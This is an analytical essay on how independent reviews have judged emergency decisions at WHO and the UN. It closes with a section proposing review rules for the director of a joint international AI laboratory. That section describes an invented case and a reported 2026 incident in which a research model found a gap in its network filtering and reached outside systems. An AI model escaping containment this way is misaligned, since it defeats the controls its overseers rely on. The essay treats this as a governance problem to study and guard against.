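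A proposal can also be carried out and still fail, so a count of implemented recommendations can overstate success. The interim panel had suggested insurance to compensate countries for any economic damage that followed from reporting an outbreak. The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, partly on this principle, and Japan and Germany pledged money for it. In 2021 the secretariat of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged that the facility had not fulfilled its promises during COVID-19.

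### The committee that watches WHO's emergency work

The interim panel wanted an independent board to oversee the new emergency centre. The board would have guided the centre's development and reported on it to the Executive Board, the Health Assembly and the UN's main committee of humanitarian agencies. Its chair would also have reported every year to the UN General Assembly on global health security.

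Published accounts disagree about what happened to this proposal. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal write that the Secretariat's response neither acknowledged nor pursued it, whereas Moon and colleagues describe the emergencies programme as "governed by an independent oversight and advisory committee". The accounts differ mostly because Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal cite only the Secretariat's management response, which UNEG's *Ebola interim assessment* dates to August 2015, and WHO created the committee the following year.

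The Advisory Group carried the proposal forward. Chan had appointed its 19 members in July 2015, with David Nabarro, the UN's special representative on Ebola, as chair. In its first report that November, the group called for an "external, independent oversight body" to measure the programme against set benchmarks (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Advisory Group observations on WHO's core mandate, fundamental principles and critical functions*, 2015). Nabarro told reporters that Chan had accepted the group's recommendations, according to CIDRAP's *Panel suggests separate WHO subgroup for outbreaks*. The first terms of reference for the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee date from 5 May 2016. Later that month, the Health Assembly welcomed the programme and approved a $160 million budget increase to start it (WHO, 2017).

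Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal are therefore right about the response, though they are wrong if they mean that nothing followed. But "governed" overstates the committee's role. According to WHO (2023), its purpose is to "oversee and guide" the programme, advise the Director-General and report its findings to the Assembly. It cannot give orders to staff or decide the budget. The Director-General established it, appoints its members and has approved changes to its terms of reference. It first reported to the Executive Board and the Assembly, but WHO notes that since 2018 it has reported to the Assembly "through the Director-General". This dependence stems partly from the interim panel, which had wanted the Director-General to set up the board.

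The committee's members are outside experts who travel to countries and regional offices, interview staff and publish an annual report. In 2019, for instance, they visited the Democratic Republic of Congo, where WHO was fighting a large Ebola outbreak. Felicity Harvey, who chaired the committee in 2020, credited the programme with "a high degree of operational success", according to Devex's *Enough for Ebola but not for pandemics*, although the committee also had concerns. *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic* (Ravelo, 2020) reported that in May 2020 the committee suggested an independent review of WHO's response to COVID-19. The Assembly called for one that same month, so the suggestion probably made little difference.

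WHO's tracking system provides the clearest record of the committee's influence. By 6 March 2024 the committee had made 315 recommendations, and WHO counted 201 of them, or 64 percent, as fully implemented. WHO had declined only one, and the rest were mostly in progress or open-ended. These figures come from a report by the Director-General, whose organization had to carry out most of the work, and they count a revised procedure the same as a major reform. They do show that a permanent body can follow up on the same recommendation for years, which a temporary panel cannot do.

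The committee has also criticized WHO's leadership. In its 2026 report, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, the committee objected that WHO had downgraded the post of the programme's head and that the Director-General now filled it directly, without the original competitive selection. It called this a "substantial erosion" of the post's authority. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which often criticizes WHO, but the committee's own words support this part of the account. Ramakrishnan adds that member states paid the criticism little attention. The committee can therefore be frank about the Director-General who appoints it, but it depends on governments to act on its findings.

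### Whether reforms within the head's control went further

Many of these results fit a pattern in which changes that needed votes or donors were harder to carry out. Chan could reorganize staff and set up a committee largely on her own authority, and she had done both within a year of the interim panel's final report. Raising dues required votes and took seven years. The contingency fund depends on donors and has repeatedly fallen short of its target.

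The oversight committee's figures weakly support the same conclusion. WHO had implemented 72 of the 109 recommendations addressed to the emergencies programme, or 66 percent, and 126 of the 199 addressed to WHO more widely, or 63 percent. Member states had implemented three of the seven addressed to them, or 43 percent. One more would have raised their rate to 57 percent, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

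Several of the seven Ebola reports recommended that WHO become more open and more accountable for its failures, through measures such as a freedom-of-information policy and an inspector general. Chan could have started on these without the large sums that an emergency workforce required. Yet Moon and colleagues found no new transparency policy and no organization-wide accountability mechanism. The head of an organization has less reason to hurry with reforms that expose the leadership to criticism than with those that give it more staff and equipment.

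After COVID-19, governments agreed on difficult changes. They raised their dues, amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted a new Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The pattern is therefore stronger for recommendations that need money than for those that need votes. However, the Agreement cannot come into force until governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them. They had not done so as of May 2026, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response.

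A head's authority is not enough to carry out recommendations. Chan was able to design the emergencies programme, but she could not guarantee that her successors would have the money to staff it. The Assembly's $160 million increase gave WHO permission to spend, but WHO still had to raise the money. People's Health Movement's *Reform of WHO's work in health emergency management* records that in April 2016 donors had covered only 42 percent of the core emergencies budget and 13 percent of the budget for outbreaks and crises. In March 2023, 930 of the programme's 2,716 planned posts were vacant, mainly for lack of funds.

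Reforms that depend on an organization's head are also easier to reverse. WHO's emergency programme was meant to have one workforce, one budget and one line of authority, because confusion between headquarters and the regional offices had slowed the response to Ebola. By 2026, the committee warned, the Director-General was delegating more and more decisions about emergency staff and budgets to the regional directors. WHO had also lost 23 percent of its emergency workforce. The delegation restores part of the arrangement the reform was supposed to replace, though some of it may be sensible because regional staff are closer to an outbreak. An amendment to the IHR takes much longer to negotiate, but a new Director-General cannot undo it alone.

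### The Independent Panel's progress reports

Most review panels dissolve after they report. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reported in May 2021 but stayed active, with grants from private donors including the Skoll and Gates foundations. Its co-chairs, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, have since published a series of assessments.

*Losing Time*, the co-chairs' first follow-up assessment, came out after six months (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Global efforts toward pandemic reform agenda are moving*, 2021). They concluded that reform was too slow and "uneven" (Global Issues, *Current system will not protect us from the next pandemic*, 2021). In May 2022 Clark told reporters that the world still had "the very same tools and the same system" as in December 2019 (Cyprus Mail, *World in no better place to fight pandemics than before Covid*, 2022). This was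 too sweeping, since the same assessment acknowledged progress on WHO's funding. Johnson Sirleaf was more encouraging and pointed to concrete plans for a new pandemic fund (Scoop, *Ending COVID-19 And Preparing For The Next Pandemic Threat Could Take Years*). In 2024 the panel again warned that a new threat would probably overwhelm the world, allAfrica reported.

The September 2025 assessment is more useful because it covers each subject separately. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark credited governments with major progress on international law. They were critical of the funding, reporting that the new Pandemic Fund had received $2.25 billion since 2022, although governments had acknowledged in 2023 that poorer countries needed an additional $10 billion a year in international funding. The leaders' council the panel had proposed in 2021 still did not exist.

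By May 2026 the co-chairs were worried about who would keep monitoring progress. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had founded, was nearing the end of its mandate. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response observed that the board had worked from inside WHO with too little money and had no mandate to report to the Health Assembly. The co-chairs urged political leaders to endorse a single monitoring mechanism at a UN meeting planned for September. The board concluded, in WHO's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), that "the world is not safer from pandemics".

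These reports have kept the recommendations in public view, but they are not a neutral measure of progress, because the panel is assessing the response to its own advice while campaigning for governments to follow it. Its usual test is whether the world is ready for another pandemic, and governments could make a great deal of progress and still fail it. Targets with deadlines would be a better basis for judging progress. The panel set some in 2021, but the UN declaration of 2023 contained so few that the co-chairs found it hard to measure progress against it.

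### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

The UN's experience outside health shows that an organization can accept a review, adopt a reform and still repeat much of the original failure. Charles Petrie's 2012 *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action in Sri Lanka* examined the final months of the country's civil war in 2009, when tens of thousands of civilians may have died. Petrie, a former UN official, found that staff in Colombo and New York had been reluctant to publish casualty figures or say plainly that government forces were causing most of the deaths, partly because they feared losing access to people who needed aid. He judged the failure systemic.

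Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon responded in 2013 with an initiative called Human Rights up Front, which he could launch without amending a treaty. Through it, he told staff across the UN to treat preventing serious abuses as part of their work, and set up procedures for raising warnings at headquarters.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. António Guterres, who had succeeded Ban Ki-moon as UN Secretary-General, asked Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, to examine the UN's conduct before and during the crisis. Rosenthal's 2019 report, *A Brief and Independent Inquiry into the Involvement of the United Nations in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018*, found that some officials had favoured quiet diplomacy and others public criticism, and that the UN had never settled on a common strategy. It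 called the failure systemic and held the organization collectively responsible, without singling out any official.

Petrie's review may still have done some good, despite the second failure. The UN had little influence over Myanmar's army, and without the reform its staff might have raised even fewer warnings. But Rosenthal mainly criticized the UN's own divisions, which Human Rights up Front was supposed to help resolve. The initiative could not remove officials' reason for keeping quiet, even if they were told to speak up. Host governments still controlled access to the people in danger, and staff could not count on member states to support them if they lost that access.

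### Why a reform that follows a review may have another cause

Some of the reforms that follow a review would have happened without it, because the disaster that leads governments to order a review also frightens them into making changes. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the review, so its effect can't be observed either.

The share of reviews followed by reform can exaggerate their influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments would adopt a certain reform after six out of ten major epidemics without a review, and after seven out of ten with one. Seven reforms would follow ten reviews, but six would have happened anyway. The reviews might still be worthwhile if the extra reform saved many lives.

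In 2011, after a pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared, the influenza committee proposed a contingency fund of at least $100 million. Governments did not create one until May 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands. By then the interim panel had delivered only its first report. People's Health Movement notes that the Executive Board's resolution that January, which requested the panel's assessment, had also provided for a range of reforms. The epidemic therefore seems to have mattered more than the panel's arguments. The influenza committee may still deserve some credit, because governments in a hurry could take up its existing proposal.

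The increase in dues has a similarly mixed history. The Independent Panel called for it in May 2021, but the plan that governments adopted in 2022 came from a working group of member states that the Executive Board had set up in January 2021. The panel may have strengthened the case for a large increase, though it did not start the discussion.

The evidence that the reviews had an effect is stronger for the oversight committee, because each step is dated and documented. The interim panel's recommendations informed the Advisory Group's work, according to UNEG, and the committee existed within a year of the panel's proposal. Chan might have created a similar body anyway to reassure donors, but the reviews very probably influenced its timing and purpose.

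*Building on the Past*, a paper by the secretariat of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, tries to explain why governments adopted some recommendations and not others. It found that the successful ones shared the momentum of a crisis, greater political attention, available money, and the avoidance of long negotiations. But it drew these factors from the recommendations that succeeded. The rejected increase in dues also had momentum and attention, since Ebola was still spreading when the Assembly voted in May 2015. Those two factors therefore cannot explain why governments accepted the fund and rejected the increase. Money and ease of negotiation are better explanations, although the 2024 IHR amendments show that a large enough crisis can overcome the difficulty of negotiating.

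Reviewers' choice of recommendations also affects how successful they appear. The interim panel welcomed a larger emergency workforce that Chan was already planning. Such an endorsement may help the organization's head raise money for the plan, but the plan's completion is weak evidence of the reviewers' influence. A panel could improve its record by recommending only what the organization already intended to do, while one that asked for sanctions on governments would have a poor record even if it had identified the right problem.

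## What reviews cost leaders, and how they affect the next decision

A critical review can lead to an organization's head losing the job, a second term or their reputation, and to the organization losing money. None of the heads in these cases lost office because of a review, and the three who later sought another term all won it. But fear of criticism may change a leader's next decision even if nobody is dismissed, and WHO's alarms since 2009 offer some evidence of whether it does.

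### Office and re-election

| Head | Reviews | What happened to the head |
|---|---|---|
| **Boutros Boutros-Ghali, UN** | Rwanda inquiry, 1999 | The United States had already vetoed a second term in 1996 |
| **Kofi Annan, UN** | Rwanda inquiry, 1999; Oil-for-Food committee, 2005 | Won a second term in 2001 and completed it in 2006 |
| **Margaret Chan, WHO** | Influenza committee, 2011; Ebola panel, 2015 | Won a second term in 2012 and completed it in 2017 |
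| **Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO** | Independent Panel and IHR committee on COVID-19, 2021 | Won a second term in 2022 |

The timing of the reviews helped protect Chan. Governments reappointed her unopposed a year after the influenza committee cleared WHO of malfeasance. When the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel criticized her in July 2015, she was already in the second of the two terms that WHO allows and could not run again. The panel asked that the Director-General to be elected in 2017 be committed to the emergency centre it was proposing.

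Tedros did face re-election, but no government had nominated a rival by the time nominations closed in September 2021, four months after the COVID-19 reviews reached the Health Assembly. An unopposed election is weak evidence of approval, but governments that blamed him for his handling of the outbreak in January 2020 passed up a chance to oppose him. A challenger would have found little in the reviews to use against him, because the Independent Panel described his actions without judging them.

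No governing body used any of these reviews to censure or remove an organization's head. The Director-General's contract allows the Assembly to end the appointment early only for reasons of "exceptional gravity", and a late alarm that several senior advisers had recommended would be hard to describe that way.

Governments can remove the head of an international organization without an independent review if enough of them want to. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to dismiss its Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States. No independent review had examined his conduct, and the International Labour Organization's tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Boutros-Ghali also lost his post because the United States opposed him, three years before an inquiry reported on his role during the Rwandan genocide.

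### Money and reputation

The largest financial penalty also came before the independent review began. On 14 April 2020 President Donald Trump suspended American payments to WHO, accusing it of mismanaging and covering up the spread of the coronavirus. He said his administration would examine WHO's conduct while the money was on hold. The Assembly called for an independent evaluation the following month, and the reviewers reported a year after that. By then Trump had given formal notice of withdrawal and his successor, Joe Biden, had cancelled it.

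Trump ordered another withdrawal in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform. The order came after the reviews, but it was nearly the opposite of what the Independent Panel had recommended, which was to give WHO more secure funding. The timing of both decisions matches American elections much more closely than it matches any finding about Tedros, who kept his post throughout.

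Much of the harm from cutting WHO's funding also fell on people who had no part in the decisions of January 2020. The legal researcher Reza Khabook, in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), notes that the United States had been WHO's largest contributor and that the shortfall forced WHO to reduce or end programmes, including some in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Both countries had an Ebola emergency within months of the American departure.

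Governments had kept WHO's compulsory dues flat for many years before the Ebola epidemic, so their refusal to raise them in May 2015 was not necessarily a punishment for its Ebola response. The interim panel calculated that WHO's mainly dollar-based resources had lost a third of their purchasing power since 2000.

Damage to reputation is harder to measure, and the head shares it with the organization. After Ebola, some organizations and individuals suggested moving WHO's emergency work to a new agency or another part of the UN. The panel rejected both ideas. It estimated that a new agency would take one to two years to become operational and cost at least $100 million to set up, plus at least that much each year in overheads. It recommended strengthening WHO instead. That was probably the sensible choice, but it meant WHO came out of the review of its failure with a larger mandate and a claim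 to more money.

### Who was disciplined over sexual abuse in Congo

One inquiry into a WHO emergency did lead to dismissals. In September 2020, The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that more than 50 women had accused aid workers of sexually exploiting or abusing them during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo. Many of the women accused men who said they worked for WHO. The next month, Tedros appointed an independent commission led by Aïchatou Mindaoudou, a former foreign minister of Niger, and Julienne Lusenge, a Congolese women's rights campaigner.

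The commission reported in September 2021. It identified 83 alleged perpetrators, at least 21 of whom WHO had employed, and found both structural failures and individual negligence. WHO ended the contracts of four alleged perpetrators who were still on its payroll and put two senior officials on leave. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that UN investigators had cleared managers over their handling of one case. The investigators found that the woman fell outside the rules on exploitation because she had received no aid from WHO, so the managers had not broken WHO's policies.

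Discipline fell mainly on men hired for the field response. No managers were disciplined, and Tedros won his second term eight months after the report. The commission's work could lead to dismissals because sexual exploitation breaches staff rules that an employer can enforce, whereas advising against raising an alarm or deciding to wait breaches no rule.

The nearest equivalent during the West African epidemic was Chan's decision in 2014 to replace the heads of WHO's offices in the three affected countries. She did this before any review had begun, and it too affected her subordinates rather than her.

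### Whether criticism over influenza delayed the Ebola alarm

The Ebola panel attributed the 2014 delay partly to "the fact that WHO had been previously criticized" for declaring an emergency over influenza. If the panel is right, that criticism contributed to the disaster in West Africa, and the critics of 2010 share some responsibility for it.

The claim is plausible. Keiji Fukuda, who had publicly defended the influenza alarm, was among the officials who warned Chan against a declaration in June 2014. The panel interviewed senior staff in confidence, and some may well have said they were thinking of the earlier episode.

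The published evidence is thin, however. The panel gave the point half a sentence in a box that listed many other causes. It did not say who had been influenced or which decision had changed. It also described the criticism imprecisely, since most of it concerned the later pandemic declaration. In the emails AP published, officials argued that a declaration might harm the affected countries, rather than citing WHO's experience in 2009. Staff who had waited too long also had a reason to mention influenza in interviews, because it shifted some of the blame to their critics.

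Chan's other decisions that year suggest that she was not generally afraid of raising alarms. She declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, a month before her officials advised her not to declare one over Ebola. But polio was an easier case, because governments had been trying to eradicate it for decades and few travellers would cancel a trip over it. Earlier criticism was probably a minor cause of the Ebola delay, and it mattered because officials already had other reasons to wait.

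WHO's staff seem to have remembered the accusation rather than the influenza committee's finding of no wrongdoing. If officials were still afraid three years after the committee reported, that finding had done little to protect the next person who needed to raise an alarm.

### How blame shifts the point at which a head acts

The test used for the influenza alarm asks whether the expected loss prevented exceeds the alarm's cost to the world. A head may also consider the personal cost. Let *p* again be the probability of disaster, *F* the blame for a false alarm and *M* the blame for missing a real disaster. Raising the alarm brings expected blame of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent brings *pM*. A head who cared only about blame would raise the alarm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or:

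*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If critics punish both errors equally, this head waits to raise the alarm until disaster is more likely than not. In the invented influenza example, the alarm was worth raising at any probability above 4 percent. The head would act at that threshold only if critics blamed a missed disaster 24 times as heavily as a false alarm.

The formula explains why criticizing late alarms may not lead to earlier ones, although real leaders care about more than blame and nobody can measure *F* or *M*. The criticism raises *M*, but *F* may stay high because parliamentarians, journalists and affected governments will still complain about the next false alarm. Reviewers can lower *F* by publicly defending a justified alarm that came to nothing, if people believe them.

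### Alarms after the Ebola reviews

The next large Ebola outbreak, which Congo declared in August 2018, gave WHO an early chance to apply the lessons of 2014. Tedros convened the Emergency Committee in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time he accepted its advice not to declare a PHEIC. He declared one only in July 2019, when more than 1,600 people had died.

This suggests that the Ebola reviews did not stop WHO from declaring emergencies late. WHO did at least avoid the silence of 2014, since the committee met repeatedly and published its advice. It also sent many staff without waiting for a declaration, using the emergencies programme that the reviews had helped to create. The reviews seem to have improved the response more than they changed the threshold for declaring an emergency.

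Tedros came to rely less on his emergency committees. In January 2020 he waited a week for the COVID-19 committee to agree before declaring an emergency. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and only six were in favour. The Independent Panel had called for more precautionary declarations a year earlier, and its advice may explain the change, but he may also have grown more confident after five years as Director-General.

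### The declaration of 17 May 2026

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in the Congolese province of Ituri. Four health workers had died there within four days, according to *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a report by WHO's regional office for Africa. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for it.

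Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. He told reporters on 20 May that this was "the first time a Director-General has declared a PHEIC before convening" the committee, and that he had done so because urgent action was needed (WHO (2026)).

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the evidence available that day. Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Kampala, the capital of neighbouring Uganda, had two confirmed cases in people who had travelled from Congo, with no apparent link between them. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than WHO had detected.

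The first version of the statement also wrongly reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO withdrew the same day after a second test was negative. The remaining evidence easily supported the declaration, but a committee meeting might have allowed time to catch the mistake.

Tedros relied on Article 12 of the International Health Regulations (IHR). Khabook explains that if the affected states agree that an event is an emergency, the Director-General then seeks the committee's views on temporary recommendations. If they do not agree, the decision on whether it is an emergency must also go through the committee procedure. Tedros had consulted the health ministers of both countries. In line with this procedure, he issued only general "WHO advice" on 17 May and made formal recommendations on 22 May, after the committee had met.

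A critic could still object that the same article lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider before deciding. The article does not cover cases where that advice has not yet been requested. Nobody with standing to object seems to have done so. The objection lost most of its practical force on 19 May, when the committee agreed that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

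The committee's agreement is weaker support for the Director-General's decision than it seems. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision" as well as to decide whether the event was an emergency, according to Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, a report for Health Policy Watch. By then the declaration had been public for two days. Members who disagreed would have had to contradict the Director-General in public at the start of an epidemic, and leave governments unsure whether an emergency existed. A Director-General who declares an emergency before the committee gives its advice can act faster, but loses much of the value of that advice being independent.

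The precedent also depends on cooperative governments. WHO thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" about the risk. If the government of an affected country disputed the danger, as some national authorities did in 2014, the Director-General would still have to hear from the committee before declaring an emergency.

### Why an early alarm did not contain the epidemic

Health Policy Watch reported 608 confirmed cases in *As Ebola Spreads Global Leaders Decry Panic and Neglect Response to Outbreaks* (2026), its article on an open letter in June. The total had reached 5,794 by 26 August, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and 11,613 by 17 November, with 5,678 deaths (WHO, 2026). The West African epidemic had more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola*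 (2026), so the new epidemic had killed about half as many people within six months of the alarm.

Tedros acted quickly once he knew of the virus, but genetic sequencing suggests that it had been circulating since mid-February, according to The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). About 11 weeks passed before WHO received the alert, another 10 days before the laboratory identified the virus, and two more days before the declaration. Even if Tedros had raised the alarm on the day of the alert, he would have saved only 12 of roughly 90 days. In 2014, by contrast, WHO knew from March that it was facing Ebola, and most of the delay came afterwards.

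WHO officials gave Anderson several reasons for the slow detection. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people in the area, and the early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. The usual field tests were designed for the more common Zaire species of the virus and missed this one. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, the only place in the country that could test for it.

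US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the International Health Regulations, under which WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it. Tedros is right about the 11 weeks before the alert, when detection was mainly the job of Congo's health services, but his answer does not cover the 10 days after the alert.

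In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), Health Policy Watch columnist Mukesh Kapila concentrates on those days. Malaria and typhoid rarely kill the staff who treat them, so four deaths among health workers in four days are a classic sign of a virus like Ebola. Kapila asks whether WHO's offices in Geneva, Brazzaville and Kinshasa missed it. The question is fair, but he offers no evidence of what the officials who received the alert did next, and WHO's Africa office reports that response teams investigated in Mongbwalu. He also concludes that the available data are not enough to divide the blame between war, aid cuts and institutional failure.

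Much of the response to the declaration resembled that of 2014. WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, but within days, Khabook writes, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. Officials who fear that a declaration will harm the affected countries can now cite another example.

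By 23 August, donors had pledged $1.3 billion towards a $518 million response plan but had paid out only $333.3 million, according to the Independent Panel. Research had received more than its planned budget, while patient care had received $753,200 of the $66.5 million it needed. These figures understate the total because they exclude more than $512 million that the United States said it had committed. They still suggest that the alarm drew pledges more readily than it brought in money for treatment centres.

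WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that Uganda postponed a religious celebration that can draw two million people, and that it had detected no new case since 16 July when the committee commended it in August. But the committee called the epidemic's growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern". One declaration covered both countries, so the difference must lie in what each was able to do with it. Uganda, however, began with two known cases in its capital, while Congo began with hundreds in a war zone, so the comparison is better evidence of how difficult the task was than of either government's skill.

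### Whether the 2026 alarm shows that WHO learned

Khabook thinks the declaration applied the lessons of COVID-19, citing its speed and the amended treaty under which Tedros issued it. The timing partly supports this view, since the Independent Panel had criticized the treaty's bias towards waiting and Tedros did not wait in May 2026. But five years had passed since that criticism, and during the 2022 mpox outbreak he convened the committee in June but did not declare an emergency until July.

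The amended treaty is a weaker argument because the 2005 text already allowed the same route. Tedros could have taken that route in January 2020 if China had agreed that there was an emergency. When he explained his decision, he mentioned the virus, the fighting, the displaced population and the lack of a vaccine, but did not refer to any review.

A fast alarm is also possible without reviews. In 2009 Chan declared the influenza emergency two days after laboratories matched the Mexican and American samples, before any PHEIC had been reviewed. The facts in May 2026 were also unusually clear. The virus belonged to a known and deadly family, two countries had confirmed cases, and governments did not object.

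Tedros was also in his last term and could not seek re-election. The Independent Panel had proposed a single term partly so that Directors-General would not have to worry about re-election. The record gives little evidence for or against this idea, since four decisions about four different diseases cannot isolate the effect of an election. Chan acted quickly in 2009, when she could still run again, and slowly in 2014, when she could not. Tedros showed the opposite pattern, hesitating in 2020 with an election ahead of him and moving quickly in 2026 with none.

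The epidemic's size does not show whether the declaration was the right decision. Reviewers who refuse to condemn an alarm just because the disease turned out mild should also refuse to call one useless just because the disease spread anyway. The toll might have been higher without the declaration, but nobody can say by how much. Years of criticism for waiting most likely made it easier for Tedros to act first, in a case where the facts already favoured acting. The reviews had also concentrated on a decision that took two days in 2026, while the virus had spread undetected for 11 weeks.

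### No review yet

By early December 2026, there was no sign that any governing body had ordered an independent review of the response, so there were no terms of reference to judge. The emergency was still under way. Tedros had extended the PHEIC on 18 November, and WHO (2026) had issued updated recommendations on 27 November.

Several bodies have commented without investigating. In May, *Statement by Helen Clark, Co-Chair of the Independent Panel* promised that the panel would be "monitoring developments closely". In June, the panel and three other oversight bodies called the epidemic a "preventable disaster" in an open letter to governments. That is a strong conclusion when no one has established who knew what. The panel's August statement asked for ceasefires, money and treatment centres but did not assess WHO's decisions.

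The most likely source of an early assessment is the standing oversight committee for WHO's emergencies programme.

The Assembly next meets in May 2027, when it is also due to choose a new Director-General. Reuters' *Fifth candidate enters race to lead WHO as nominations close* (2026) named five candidates in September, and Channel Africa's *WHO names seven candidates for Director General* reported that WHO later published a list of seven. If governments order a review at that session, it will almost certainly report after Tedros has left in August 2027, when he will have no post or election at stake. The records to preserve before he leaves are those from 5 to 17 May 2026, which should show who received the alert about the dead health workers and what each recipient did with it.

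## Setting up a review of a joint AI laboratory's director

Several groups have proposed that governments build advanced AI together in one laboratory. Its director could have the power to shut down the laboratory's computers in an emergency. That would be a stronger power than that of WHO's Director-General, who can declare an emergency and give advice but cannot make anyone follow it. The laboratory's member states would have the same reasons as WHO's members to want such a decision reviewed afterwards, and they could agree on the review procedure before appointing the first director.

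### The proposals for a joint laboratory

Many of the proposals borrow the name of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three possible aims for a "CERN for AI": training the most advanced models, applying AI to public goods such as medical research, or learning to understand and control AI systems. The aim affects how much there would be to review, because a director who trains the most advanced models may have to decide overnight whether to stop one, a choice that a director who applies existing models to medicine will seldom face.

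*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a consortium of states to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends four institutions, including a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours a CERN for AI that would develop the technology safely and in the global interest, though he is not sure it is the right overall plan.

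In Europe, the International Center for Future Generations proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy AI. It wanted leaders who could "hit the ground running" and a governance structure that balanced decisiveness with oversight. The organization, renamed the Centre for Future Generations, then published an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025). Balancing decisiveness with oversight is sensible, but it leaves open who would examine a director's decision and what could follow from the findings.

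The most concrete plan comes from the research organization Forethought. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which states founded to own a global satellite network, is a better model than CERN because AGI will mainly have commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a draft treaty in plain English, under which nine founding members would pay companies to develop AGI and the leaders of all nine would have access to "kill switches" in the data centres.

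The draft treaty names no director and has no clause on reviewing emergency decisions. Forethought calls the text work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, so it has probably not rejected the idea. Such a clause would matter because of the treaty's voting rules. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Ordering a review is not on the list of major decisions that need two-thirds, so the United States could order or refuse one alone. Adding reviews to that list would not help the other members, because they would hold only 48 percent between them and any review that depends on a vote would still need US support.

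The draft also gives several people the power to stop a model. A prime minister could use a kill switch, and a contractor's chief executive could halt the work before any government heard of a problem. A review clause would therefore have to cover whoever made the decision, and the laboratory's contracts would have to give reviewers access to contractors' records.

### An invented case

Nine states own a laboratory that is training a new model. On the morning of day 1, monitoring software reports that the model has reached a computer outside the laboratory's closed network, using the login details of engineers from two member states. The director halts the training run within the hour and suspends both members' access to all the laboratory's systems. She tells the governing body on day 3. Engineers close the gap in the network at the end of day 5, but she keeps the run halted for another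 week of tests, which find nothing else. After twelve days she restarts it and restores the two members' access. Nobody finds any harm. The two members accuse her of using a technical fault as a pretext to shut them out.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a similar situation in 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September one of its research models found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

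OpenAI said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and done more testing. It therefore set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. A private company can do this with its own computers, within the law. In the invented case, nine governments are paying for computers that stand idle, and two of them cannot use what they paid for.

### Starting the review and choosing the reviewers

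The treaty should make the review start automatically, so that the two angry members don't have to win a vote and the director can't avoid scrutiny by restarting the run before the governing body meets. Reasonable triggers would be a halt of more than three days, any suspension of a member's access, and any top-level safety alert after which the run continued for a day. Drafters could easily forget the last of these, because a decision to do nothing produces no visible event. In the invented case, the suspensions trigger the review on day 1.

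Someone other than the director has to commission the review. WHO's Directors-General set up the reviews of their own decisions, a problem the IMF avoids by having a permanent evaluation office. A laboratory's governing body could appoint an evaluator for a single fixed term, with a budget that the director cannot cut. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2024, when it made its safety committee an independent body, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*.

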